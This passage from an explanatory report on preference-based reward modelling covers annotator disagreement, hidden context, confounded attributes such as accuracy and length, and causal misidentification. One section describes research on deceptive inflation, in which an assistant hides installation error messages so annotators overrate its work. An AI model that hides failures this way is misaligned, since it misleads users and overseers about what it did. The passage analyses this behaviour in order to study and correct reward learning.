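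The same labels also support different rewards if developers make different assumptions about what annotators were judging. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. Most people would probably prefer the escape. The usual assumption is that people compare the total reward within each clip. If so, the label is evidence that scraping a wall earns more than speeding along untouched. Knox and colleagues instead propose that people compare regret, meaning how far the driver's actions fall short of the best available ones. The label is then compatible with a penalty for the scrape.

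"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proves that unlimited preferences based on regret always identify a reward with the right set of best policies, while preferences based on total reward sometimes don't. Regret also predicted people's choices better than total reward did in a grid-world game. The two assumptions agree for complete responses to one prompt if nothing follows them. In a longer conversation they can differ, because a clarifying question may earn little reward by itself yet be the best thing to write.

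### What an even split of votes means

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 50 choose each. Training gives the two responses equal scores. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that at least three situations would produce these votes. Every annotator might be unsure and choose A half the time if asked repeatedly. Fifty annotators might firmly prefer A while the other 50 firmly prefer B. Or the annotators might have no preference and have picked a response only because the form required one.

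To separate these cases, Saravanan and colleagues describe each annotator z by two numbers. One, a(z), is the chance that z has no preference between A and B. The other, m(z), is the chance that z prefers A minus the chance that z prefers B, so it runs from −1 to +1. Three quantities then describe the whole group:

- μ, the aggregate preference, is the average of m(z).
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m(z) across annotators.
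- α, the non-binary mass, is the average of a(z).

If annotators without a preference choose by tossing a fair coin, the share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2. Unlimited votes therefore reveal μ exactly. They reveal nothing else, because the same votes are compatible with every combination of τ and α that satisfies

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

These limits follow from the definitions. Someone who has no preference 30% of the time can't lean towards either response by more than 0.7, and in general |m(z)| ≤ 1 − a(z). Averaging this over annotators gives the limit on α. Since m(z) lies between −1 and +1, its square is no larger than |m(z)|, so the average square is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from the average square gives the variance, and therefore the limit on τ. Saravanan and colleagues complete the theorem by constructing a group of annotators for every combination within the limits.

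With an even split, μ is 0 and the permitted combinations form a triangle with the three situations at its corners. Developers can tell the situations apart if they ask some annotators the same question twice and let some annotators abstain. The table gives the expected results for 100 annotators.

| | Everyone unsure | Two firm camps | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent disagreement τ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
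| Non-binary mass α | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary votes: A / B | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Asked twice: A both times / B both times / switched | 25 / 25 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 25 / 25 / 50 |
| Allowed to abstain: A / B / abstained | 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Repeating questions distinguishes annotators in the firm camps from the rest, but it doesn't separate those with no preference from those who are unsure. Letting annotators abstain identifies those with no preference, but it doesn't separate the firm camps from the unsure. Identifying all three quantities requires both methods.

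We can calculate τ from the repeats. The rate at which two different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals τ/2. For the firm camps, the difference is 0.5 − 0, so τ is 1.

Lopsided votes have the same problem. If A wins 70% of the votes, μ is 0.4. This could happen because everyone leans towards A by 70 to 30, because 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, or because 40% firmly prefer A and 60% have no preference. In all three cases, two different annotators disagree 42% of the time. The same annotator, asked twice, switches 42% of the time in the first case, never in the second, and 30% of the time in the third. Training gives A the same lead of 0.85 points in each case, so anyone who describes that lead as "most people think A is somewhat better" is guessing which case holds.

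Repeats measure τ only if the second answer is independent of the first, given the annotator's views. An annotator who has no preference, picks at random, and then remembers and repeats that pick looks like someone with a firm opinion. The assumption that people without a preference choose either response with equal probability may well be false too. If they tend to pick the longer response, for example, the votes no longer identify even μ, and a reward model fitted to them will favour length although nobody preferred it.

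The remedies can require many votes for a single comparison. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee the right diagnosis when τ and α are not too close to the chosen cut-offs. For a distance of 0.2 from the cut-offs and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 15,300 ordinary votes, 3,800 repeated pairs and 240 votes with an option to abstain. These numbers are sufficient but probably far larger than necessary. In simulations, the combined method diagnosed the cases reliably with 512 ordinary votes per comparison and at most 64 of each extra kind. A developer could also average the disagreement formula over many comparisons to estimate how much of the disagreement in a dataset is persistent, without diagnosing each pair.

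Even a correct diagnosis does not explain why people disagree. Groups that consistently disagree may hold different values or may have understood the instructions differently. An annotator who abstains may find the responses equally good, find them too different to compare, or be refusing the task.

### When annotators judge by different standards

A reward model has to give one score to a response even if half of its annotators judged helpfulness and the other half judged harmlessness. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is not in the reward model's input, including who the annotator was, which instructions they followed, and passing errors of judgment.

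"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that Bradley–Terry training combines preferences that depend on hidden context using a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average chance that it beats another response from the pool. The learned scores rank responses by Borda count, assuming unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. Each vote counts equally, regardless of how much the outcome matters to the person voting.

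Their example is a college admissions assistant that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to the 80% of users with high incomes, worth −1 to them, and worth +10 to the other 20%. The average value of mentioning the grant is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so users gain overall. But 80% of the votes go against it, and after training, the response that mentions the grant ends up with a score log 4 (about 1.39) lower than the response that omits it.

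No other algorithm could reliably do better with the same labels. If the information were worth only +2 to low-income users, everyone would still vote as before, but the average value would be −0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context can't always identify even the order of the average values. The order learned from comparisons does match the order of the averages if hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every response. In the grant example it doesn't, because users differ far more about the value of mentioning the grant than about leaving it out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating preference optimisation as a measure of welfare. A developer who wants the score to mean "best for users on average" rather than "preferred by most annotators" needs information about how much each outcome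 matters to people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the model trained on harmlessness labels for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. Enough helpfulness could outweigh harm in the combined score, so the score should not be interpreted as helpfulness with a firm limit on harm.

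Their remedy is to predict a range of values for each response instead of a single score. One version learns a mean and a standard deviation. The means accounted for 89% of the total variation (r²) in the helpfulness data, 77% in the harmlessness data and 53% in the combination. A second version, which predicts a probability for each of several values, showed the same pattern. When the researchers judged each response by the low end of this second version's range, the jailbreak rate fell to 13.4%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

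A low r² is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. The researchers' definition of hidden context includes individual inconsistency, so r² could be low because annotators waver or because they split into firm camps. In this experiment, the researchers already knew about the two sets of instructions.

The learned ranges also have no fixed scale. If a model doubles every mean and every standard deviation, its predicted choices don't change. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation, but that two anchors for each response can. An anchor is the chance that the response's value exceeds a fixed threshold. For example, if the value is normally distributed and has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1.

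Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that rankings of three or more responses can identify hidden types of annotator where pairwise choices can't, even with an unlimited number of annotators. Suppose half of a group rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each person compares only one pair, the votes on every pair split evenly, just as they would if half ranked the responses A, C, B and half ranked them B, C, A. Full rankings distinguish the two cases because they show which response is always in the middle. If that response is also of medium length, the two halves may be divided over length.

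### When annotators see only part of the result

Hidden context is information that the reward model lacks. Annotators can lack information too, for instance when an assistant works with files or websites that they never see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a reward model learns from annotators who must guess at what they don't see.

In their model, an annotator sees an observation, forms a belief about what really happened, and judges the expected value under that belief. If G(s) is the true value of what happened, s, and O(s) is what the annotator sees of it, training recovers

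G_obs(s) = the average of G over what the annotator believes possible after seeing O(s)

up to a constant. In other words, it recovers how good the result looks to the annotator.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress its error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, since the user then can't fix the problem. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. An annotator who sees a log with no mention of the software thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant never tried and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, which gives an expected value of −0.6. The trained reward model therefore scores the hidden failure 3.4 points above the visible one, although it is 2 points worse.

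"Is good" and "looks good to the annotator" predict the same labels when the log shows everything that matters. When the log leaves out something that matters, the labels follow what looks good to the annotator. This can't be detected from the labels, because a fully informed annotator who valued a hidden failure at −0.6 would make the same choices. Adding more annotators with the same log and beliefs would only measure what looks good to them more precisely.

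Lang and colleagues study a policy that maximises this score. They assume that each course of events always produces the same observation, that annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry rule applied to the values they expect, that comparison data are unlimited, and that the developer trains as if annotators saw everything. They prove that if this policy is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy would not maximise the score, then the policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, it leads annotators to overestimate its results by more than the optimal policy does. In overjustification, it gives up real value, compared with the optimal policy, to stop annotators from underestimating its results. For example, an assistant might produce a long log that the user doesn't want, just to prove that an installation succeeded. Real annotators don't follow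 the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, but Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

A developer who knows exactly what annotators see and believe can correct for some of this. The labels then determine the true value up to a constant and up to any change that averages to zero under the annotators' beliefs for every possible observation. Sometimes no change of the second kind is possible, and then small errors about the beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

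In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to annotators whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If annotators think the two cases are equally likely, scoring both at 10 predicts the same choices as scoring the ordinary success at 0 and the one with suppressed messages at 20, so their comparisons can't show which scores are right. A policy trained on the second pair would suppress messages whenever it could.

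Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated annotator in four settings where ordinary training had failed to find the best policy. The corrected training found it in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the labels still left the values ambiguous. In the fourth setting, the policy continued to hide errors. With real annotators, a developer would also have to find out what each person believes about events they didn't see. It may be easier to pay for some comparisons in which annotators inspect everything the assistant did.

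## How the responses compared limit which concepts can be told apart

Annotators judge only the pairs of responses that a developer shows them, and in those pairs several attributes may always differ together. If so, no number of labels of those pairs can show which attribute led to the preference.

### Accuracy and length

Suppose a reward model's score depends on two attributes, accuracy and length, in convenient units:

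r = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · length

In every training pair, the preferred response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the rejected one. The difference vector, which lists how far the two responses differ on each attribute, is therefore always (1, 1), so a model with weights (w₁, w₂) on accuracy and length scores the preferred response w₁ + w₂ points higher. This lead is 2 points whether the model scores only accuracy, with weights (2, 0), only length, (0, 2), or both equally, (1, 1). All three models therefore give the annotators' choice a probability of 0.88 and have a loss of 0.13.

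For a short accurate response and a long wrong one, the difference vector is (1, −1), and the accurate response leads by w₁ − w₂ points, which is 2, −2 or 0.

| Weights (accuracy, length) | Probability of the preferred response in training | Probability of the short accurate response over the long wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

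Infinitely many other weights fit the training data as well as these, because only the sum of the weights affects the training predictions. Weights of (5, −3) also predict 0.88, although a model with those weights penalises length. Larger weights would fit these unanimous labels better, but doubling all the weights would still leave the models fitting equally well.

Comparing a new kind of pair could distinguish between the possible weights. Suppose annotators choose the longer, more accurate response 88% of the time, which fixes w₁ + w₂ at 2. If they also choose short accurate responses over long inaccurate ones 88% of the time, then w₁ − w₂ must also be 2, and only (2, 0) fits. If they split evenly on the new pairs, only (1, 1) fits.

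The same reasoning covers any number of attributes. Let d be the difference vector of a pair and w the list of weights, so that the predicted probability is σ(w · d). If some change v to the weights satisfies v · d = 0 for every pair in the data, then w and w + v give the same predictions for every pair. The data therefore fix the weights only along directions in which the compared responses differ.

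Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a formal guarantee with the same gap. For scores that are weighted sums of k fixed attributes, they bound the error of Bradley–Terry training on n pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((k + log(1/δ)) / n)

where ŵ is the learned list of weights, w* is the true one and C is a constant. The left side is the root mean square of (ŵ − w*) · d over the pairs in the data. If the true weights are (2, 0) and the learned ones are (0, 2), the error is (−2, 2), its product with (1, 1) is zero, and the left side is zero too. The guarantee holds perfectly for a model that has mistaken length for accuracy.

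Zhu and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many pairs there are. A pessimistic policy marks down responses that the data represent poorly, and its shortfall shrinks as data accumulate, provided that the data cover the right responses. Pessimism makes the policy cautious about the undetermined direction, but it does not determine whether the score stands for accuracy or length.

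Perfect ties are rare in real data, but near-ties still make concepts hard to tell apart. Suppose the responses differ by (1, 1) in accuracy and length in 950 of 1,000 pairs and by (1, −1) in the other 50, and annotators judge by accuracy alone, with true weights of (2, 0). The standard error is about 0.10 for the sum of the weights but 0.44 for their difference, because only the 50 unusual pairs provide information about the difference.

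### Candidate responses that are too alike

Developers usually sample the responses from one or more language models, and these models resemble one another more than people do. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model rarely writes faith-based answers, almost no pair will include one of each, and developers can't learn from the labels who prefers which.

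The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose among responses that varied along two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. Twenty-one language models answered the same prompts in English, and nearly all of their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that matched only 41% of the human preferences. When a model produced four responses to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. More random sampling did not reliably increase the variety of values, since responses can differ in wording but express the same values.

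Zhang and colleagues then changed the responses but kept the labelling rule the same. A GPT-4o judge labelled pairs according to one chosen value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained language models on the labels. With ordinary samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value at about the chance rate, even when the candidate responses came from 21 different models. When a single model instead wrote all four candidates at once, with an instruction to "represent diverse values", win rates rose to around 70–90%. The judge made some mistakes, but it applied the same standard to every dataset, so the choice of responses likely caused the difference. One of the training methods was DPO, so the failure extends to implicit reward models.

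### Measurable and expressed preferences

A developer can find out which attributes vary in a dataset before paying for any labels. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls these the dataset's measurable preferences. If both responses in every pair are secular, for example, the dataset can't be used to measure a preference for secular answers. In the (1, 1) example, the only measurable preference is for accuracy and length together. The paper's term for the attributes that predict which response annotators chose is expressed preferences.

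They convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises the text, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair, and the sign of a feature shows which response has more of it. Because the autoencoder is trained on text embeddings rather than a reward model's hidden vectors, its features describe how the responses in the data differ, not what a reward model has learned.

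Second, GPT-5 describes each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature is strongly active. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 held-out pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the model's labels correlate significantly with the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, only about 5 of 32 passed.

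Third, they fit a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β · z + γ · Δlength)

Here z is the feature's activity, Δlength is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. The effect is reported as a change in win rate, so −30% means that a response wins 30 percentage points less often when it has more of the feature than when its rival does, at the same difference in length. Controlling for length works only if the feature and length sometimes vary separately. In the (1, 1) data, the regression could not separate the two effects either.

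The researchers applied this method to seven datasets: votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots' responses; Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected with their more varied candidates; HH-RLHF; PRISM, which contains conversations about values and controversial topics; Reddit comments ranked by upvotes; PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset; and the Tulu 3 training mixture. They measured prediction with AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. This short list of features achieved nearly all of the reward model's improvement on LMArena, where the features reached 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, but less than half of it on HH-RLHF, where the figures were 0.587 and 0.789.

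The method is also a poor guide to accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in math and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The number of measurable preferences also depends on how finely one divides them. On Community Alignment, a dictionary of 32 features produced 24 distinct features with reliable descriptions, while one of 128 produced 72.

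To check the features, the researchers compared them with reasons that Community Alignment's annotators had written for their choices. A judge model matched 60.4% of the reasons to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for inactive features picked at random. This is encouraging, but Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed that people will readily justify a choice they never made. A match may mean only that the autoencoder detected the same conspicuous thing the annotator noticed. Three outside researchers also rated 47 features that predicted preferences and judged all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful.

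PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the candidate responses matter. Annotators for both datasets were told to start conversations about values. In PRISM, responses to questions about abortion or religion differed mainly in whether the model engaged or declined. In Community Alignment, responses differed in substance, with one offering practical steps, for example, and another advice about mindset. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference to sampling, because PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment prompted one model to produce responses reflecting diverse values.

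In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) build on this approach by using autoencoder features to predict, before training, what a language model will learn from preference data. With this method they found that preference training on Dolci, a common open dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak. They treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, which requires the rewarded behaviours to be statistically independent. Where accuracy and length always occur together, that assumption fails and any division of the reward between them is arbitrary.

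### Reversed preferences and refusals

Across datasets, annotators generally liked direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. To compare other preferences, Movva and colleagues had a judge model mark the same attributes in 10,000 random response pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stressed harms raised it on Reddit but lowered it on Community Alignment. LMArena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, while in PRISM informality had the most negative effect of all the attributes compared.

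These reversals may reflect differences in the prompts and alternatives as well as the annotators, so they don't necessarily mean that people hold opposite values. A joke on Reddit is compared with other people's comments, while a joke in HH-RLHF is compared with an assistant's attempt to help. "Annotators like jokes" is therefore a poor description of what a reward model learns from any one dataset. Developers often mix datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture might average the two preferences or learn which kind of conversation each one applies to.

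Refusals had the largest effect on LMArena, lowering the win rate by 31 percentage points. Where the feature was most active, one response correctly refused a toxic request, and users overwhelmingly chose the other, which often complied. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the LMArena labels and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It chose correctly on 8.9% of the safety questions, where guessing would get 25%. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and performance on other subjects stayed within the margin of error. Because only these labels changed, they must have caused much of the original failure.

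The experiment doesn't show why users voted as they did. In these pairs, a user who dislikes refusals and a user who simply wants what they asked for would vote the same way. Comparing refusals with useless answers would help distinguish them, since only the first user would reliably prefer the useless answer. The new labels record the researchers' decision about what the reward model should learn, rather than anyone's preference.

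Movva and colleagues separated two interpretations of another LMArena result. Responses that avoided sexual descriptions won 14 percentage points less often, and the dislike of refusals can't fully explain this. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature, and it stayed the same when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal (8.8% of the data). They could test this only because some responses avoided sexual content without refusing.

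### Sustainability or irrelevance

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The feature was active in 13% of pairs. Annotators may have disliked the topic, or they may have disliked answers that strayed from the question.

The examples better fit a concept of irrelevance. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response urged them to rent or buy second-hand for environmental reasons. Another asked how to build a website as a beginner, and the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. The way the dataset was made explains such responses, because a model instructed to represent diverse values will insert a value where nobody asked for one.

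The annotators' politics also make a general hostility to sustainability less likely, since Movva and colleagues note that 75% of them identified as centrist or left-leaning. One annotator praised a chosen response about a restaurant in Barcelona for its locally sourced and sustainable ingredients. Among the other features, responses did better when they did not emphasise community (+20%) or technological solutions (+19%), and worse when they offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (−25%). Practical answers that avoided turning the question into an ethical or political one gained 36%. The same people are unlikely to object to communities, technology, spirituality and the environment, but an objection to answers that change the subject would explain all four results.

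Some evidence suggests that annotators' attitudes to sustainability also mattered. The size of the sustainability effect varied significantly with annotators' politics and country, and it varied more between individuals than most effects did. The researchers' estimates of its average and spread imply that about a tenth of annotators favoured such responses. If irrelevance were the only objection, politics should matter less. But people who care about the environment may also find it relevant to more questions, so this variation fits both interpretations. Irrelevance is probably the main objection, and attitudes to the topic may add to it.

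This case has the same structure as accuracy and length. The two attributes are "mentions sustainability" and "strays from the question", and in the fashion and website examples the rejected response has one more unit of each. If the effect is symmetric around an even split, a response that mentions sustainability wins about 33% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a score 0.71 points lower. Penalizing the topic puts a weight of −0.71 on the first attribute, while penalizing irrelevance puts that weight on the second.

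Suppose a user asks how to make a wedding greener, and one response discusses sustainability while the other ignores it. The difference vector is (1, −1). The response that discusses sustainability wins 33% of the time under the first interpretation and 67% under the second. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model may also apply its penalty to prompts like this one, where sustainability matters. Including such prompts in the training data would guard against this. Developers can also create the missing contrasts by editing responses and training on the edited versions.

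The method makes "mentions sustainability" a more likely label than one about relevance, because it computes features from the responses alone, while relevance also depends on the prompt. In a separate test with full embeddings, adding interactions between prompt and response raised the average AUC only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.726, but the gain on HH-RLHF was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674. Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to extract principles from preference data, tended to miss the sustainability effect and find broader principles such as answering directly.

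### Causal misidentification

Movva and colleagues state that their features correlate with annotators' choices but may not cause them. Their regression controls for length, but any other property that accompanies a feature can make the feature appear to have an effect. They add that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it causes the choices. Researchers use the terms causal misidentification and causal confusion for cases where a model attributes a preference to something that only accompanies the real reason for it.

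In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots for an early systematic study of the problem. They generated the labels from a known reward, so they could check what a learned reward had missed. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth. In nearly all the training episodes, the spoon approached from the front, where its distance to the mouth and its signed coordinate shrink together. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed coordinate. At 20 cm in front of the mouth, both are 20. At 20 cm past it, the distance is still 20 but the coordinate is −20, which the model scored as better than reaching the mouth. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the head.

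The reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons and ordered 97.6% of test pairs correctly. But the policy trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. The results were worse in two other tasks.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
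| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so a failure of reinforcement learning does not explain these numbers. In the feeding task, the learned reward was 277 for the bad policy and 124 for the good one, while the true rewards were −27 and 129. Test accuracy was high despite this error because the test pairs came from the same kinds of episodes as the training pairs.

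Deleting irrelevant inputs helped the reaching robot, whose reward model had picked up a slight correlation between reward and joint speed. It did not solve the problem for the feeding robot, where the reward did depend on the spoon's position but the model had learned the wrong relationship between them. Tien and colleagues therefore stress data coverage as well as the choice of inputs.

Researchers still try to remove such errors through the design of the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides what the model represents into causal factors and non-causal ones, such as length and style, and tries to keep the non-causal factors out of the score. But classifying length as non-causal needs support from outside the (1, 1) data, because those labels alone are equally consistent with calling length the cause and filtering out accuracy.

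### What the comparisons would have to include

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which preference labels do reveal causes. They treat each comparison as an experiment in which the prompt and the two responses are the treatment and the annotator's choice is the outcome. Three standard assumptions are then enough to predict how people would choose in comparisons they never made:

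- Consistency: the recorded label is the choice that the annotator would make when shown that prompt and those responses.
- Unconfoundedness: no unmeasured factor affects both which texts an annotator sees and what that annotator prefers.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Unconfoundedness often fails when annotators write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, may ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. A reward model could then overestimate how much other users like jargon.

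Positivity cannot hold for raw text, since no dataset contains every possible response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker assumptions. The reward must depend only on a limited set of underlying factors, such as completeness and conciseness, and every combination of those factors must have some chance of appearing. When preferences also depend on the kind of annotator, every combination must be possible for each kind, a condition called overlap. The accuracy-and-length data do not meet the second assumption, because no pair contains a short accurate response and a long wrong one.

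To measure how much harm near-violations do, they used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with separate scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, then built training sets in which the two scores correlated to different degrees. They tested on one set of pairs with the same correlation as the training data and another with a negative correlation.

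| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Suppose one response scores 5 for truthfulness and 2 for following instructions, and another scores 1 and 4. The true reward favours the second response, 3.25 to 2.75, while a model that weights both attributes equally favours the first, 3.5 to 2.5. Yet the two rewards would agree on nearly every pair in which the scores rise and fall together. Accuracy in the right-hand column is 4.8 points lower even with no training correlation, so the correlation doesn't explain all of the loss there. The gap grows to 9.8 points at a correlation of 0.9. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the moderate case is the realistic one. With unlimited data, the weights could be identified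 even at a correlation of 0.9.

A second experiment removed the overlap. In HH-RLHF, annotators who judged helpfulness saw mostly ordinary requests, and those who judged harmlessness saw prompts meant to provoke harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels that also applied each standard to the other group's prompts. When each standard appeared only with its own kind of prompt in training, all three of their reward models scored just under 55% on the swapped combinations. Accuracy improved as they added swapped combinations to the training data. Changes to the models' architecture also helped, especially one that discouraged the network from encoding the kind of prompt, but they did not solve the problem when training included no swapped combinations.

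These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that data from several sources may identify causes under weaker assumptions. For example, if accurate answers are longer in one dataset and shorter in another, combining the two can separate accuracy from length, which neither could do alone. This assumes that annotators apply the same standard in both datasets, and the reversals between LMArena and HH-RLHF are a reason for caution about that assumption.

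A reward model needs more than coverage to be accurate. Pukdee and colleagues used the same UltraFeedback comparisons to test models trained on different datasets. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF separated chosen from rejected responses by reasonably large margins, but they did worse than a model trained on Reddit comments, which connected better with the test comparisons. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own data did best. Its data connected less well than Reddit's, but its margins were much larger.

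Developers can also choose comparisons that help separate interpretations. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried this in small grid worlds where an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so calm water predicts success in episodes that go straight to the goal. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the episode whose ranking should most reduce uncertainty about the reward model, then adds it to a complete ranking of the episodes picked so far. In a version with lava, the algorithm earned an average return of 17.7, versus 8.7 for ordinary preference learning.

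The evidence is modest, with five runs per task and no clear gain in one of the six tasks. Selecting individual pairs by expected information, without the complete ordering, was often no better than the ordinary method. The algorithm also chooses comparisons from a fixed collection of episodes. If the water had settled only at the goal in every episode, no choice of comparisons could have shown that calm water was not what mattered.

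## What the pretrained model and chance decide where the data are silent

Many reward models may fit a set of preference pairs equally well, but a training run produces only one of them. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some solutions that fit the data rather than others. For reward models, much of this bias comes from the base model. Training needs only a small change to put weight on a feature the base model already has, but a much larger one to build a new feature. The result also depends on chance, through the random starting weights of the new output layer and the random order of the training examples.

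### Why training reuses existing features

When the preferred response in every training pair is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If training stops when the weights add up to 2, a model that starts with accuracy and length weights of (0, 0) finishes at (1, 1), one that starts at (1, −1) finishes at (2, 0), and one that starts at (−1, 1) finishes at (0, 2). The labels determine only the sum of the weights, so whether the score follows accuracy, length or both depends on where the model starts.

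*LEVI* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning, uses this mechanism to explain how misleading features survive from pretraining. If the fine-tuning data are orthogonal to a feature, meaning they never vary along its direction, training can't change the feature's weight. The model then keeps using the feature even if the new data contain no misleading correlation.

The output weights of a reward model are usually new, but pretraining determines how strongly the hidden vector registers each attribute. Suppose one entry of the vector rises by 1 for each unit of accuracy and another rises by 3 for each unit of length. If both output weights start at zero and the rest of the network stays fixed, the length weight grows three times as fast. Each unit of length also changes its entry three times as much, so length ends up with nine times the influence of accuracy on the score. If long accurate responses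 lead short wrong ones by 2 points in the training pairs, accuracy contributes 0.2 points and length 1.8. The model then gives a short accurate response only a 17% chance of beating a long wrong one. Real training also changes the hidden vectors, so the ratio would not be exactly nine, but the stronger feature would still have an early advantage.

Experiments on other kinds of model support this. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites Hermann and Lampinen's finding that when two image features were equally predictive, networks typically favoured the one that a linear classifier could more easily read from their activity before training. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence after fine-tuning can be predicted from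 how easily it can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it.

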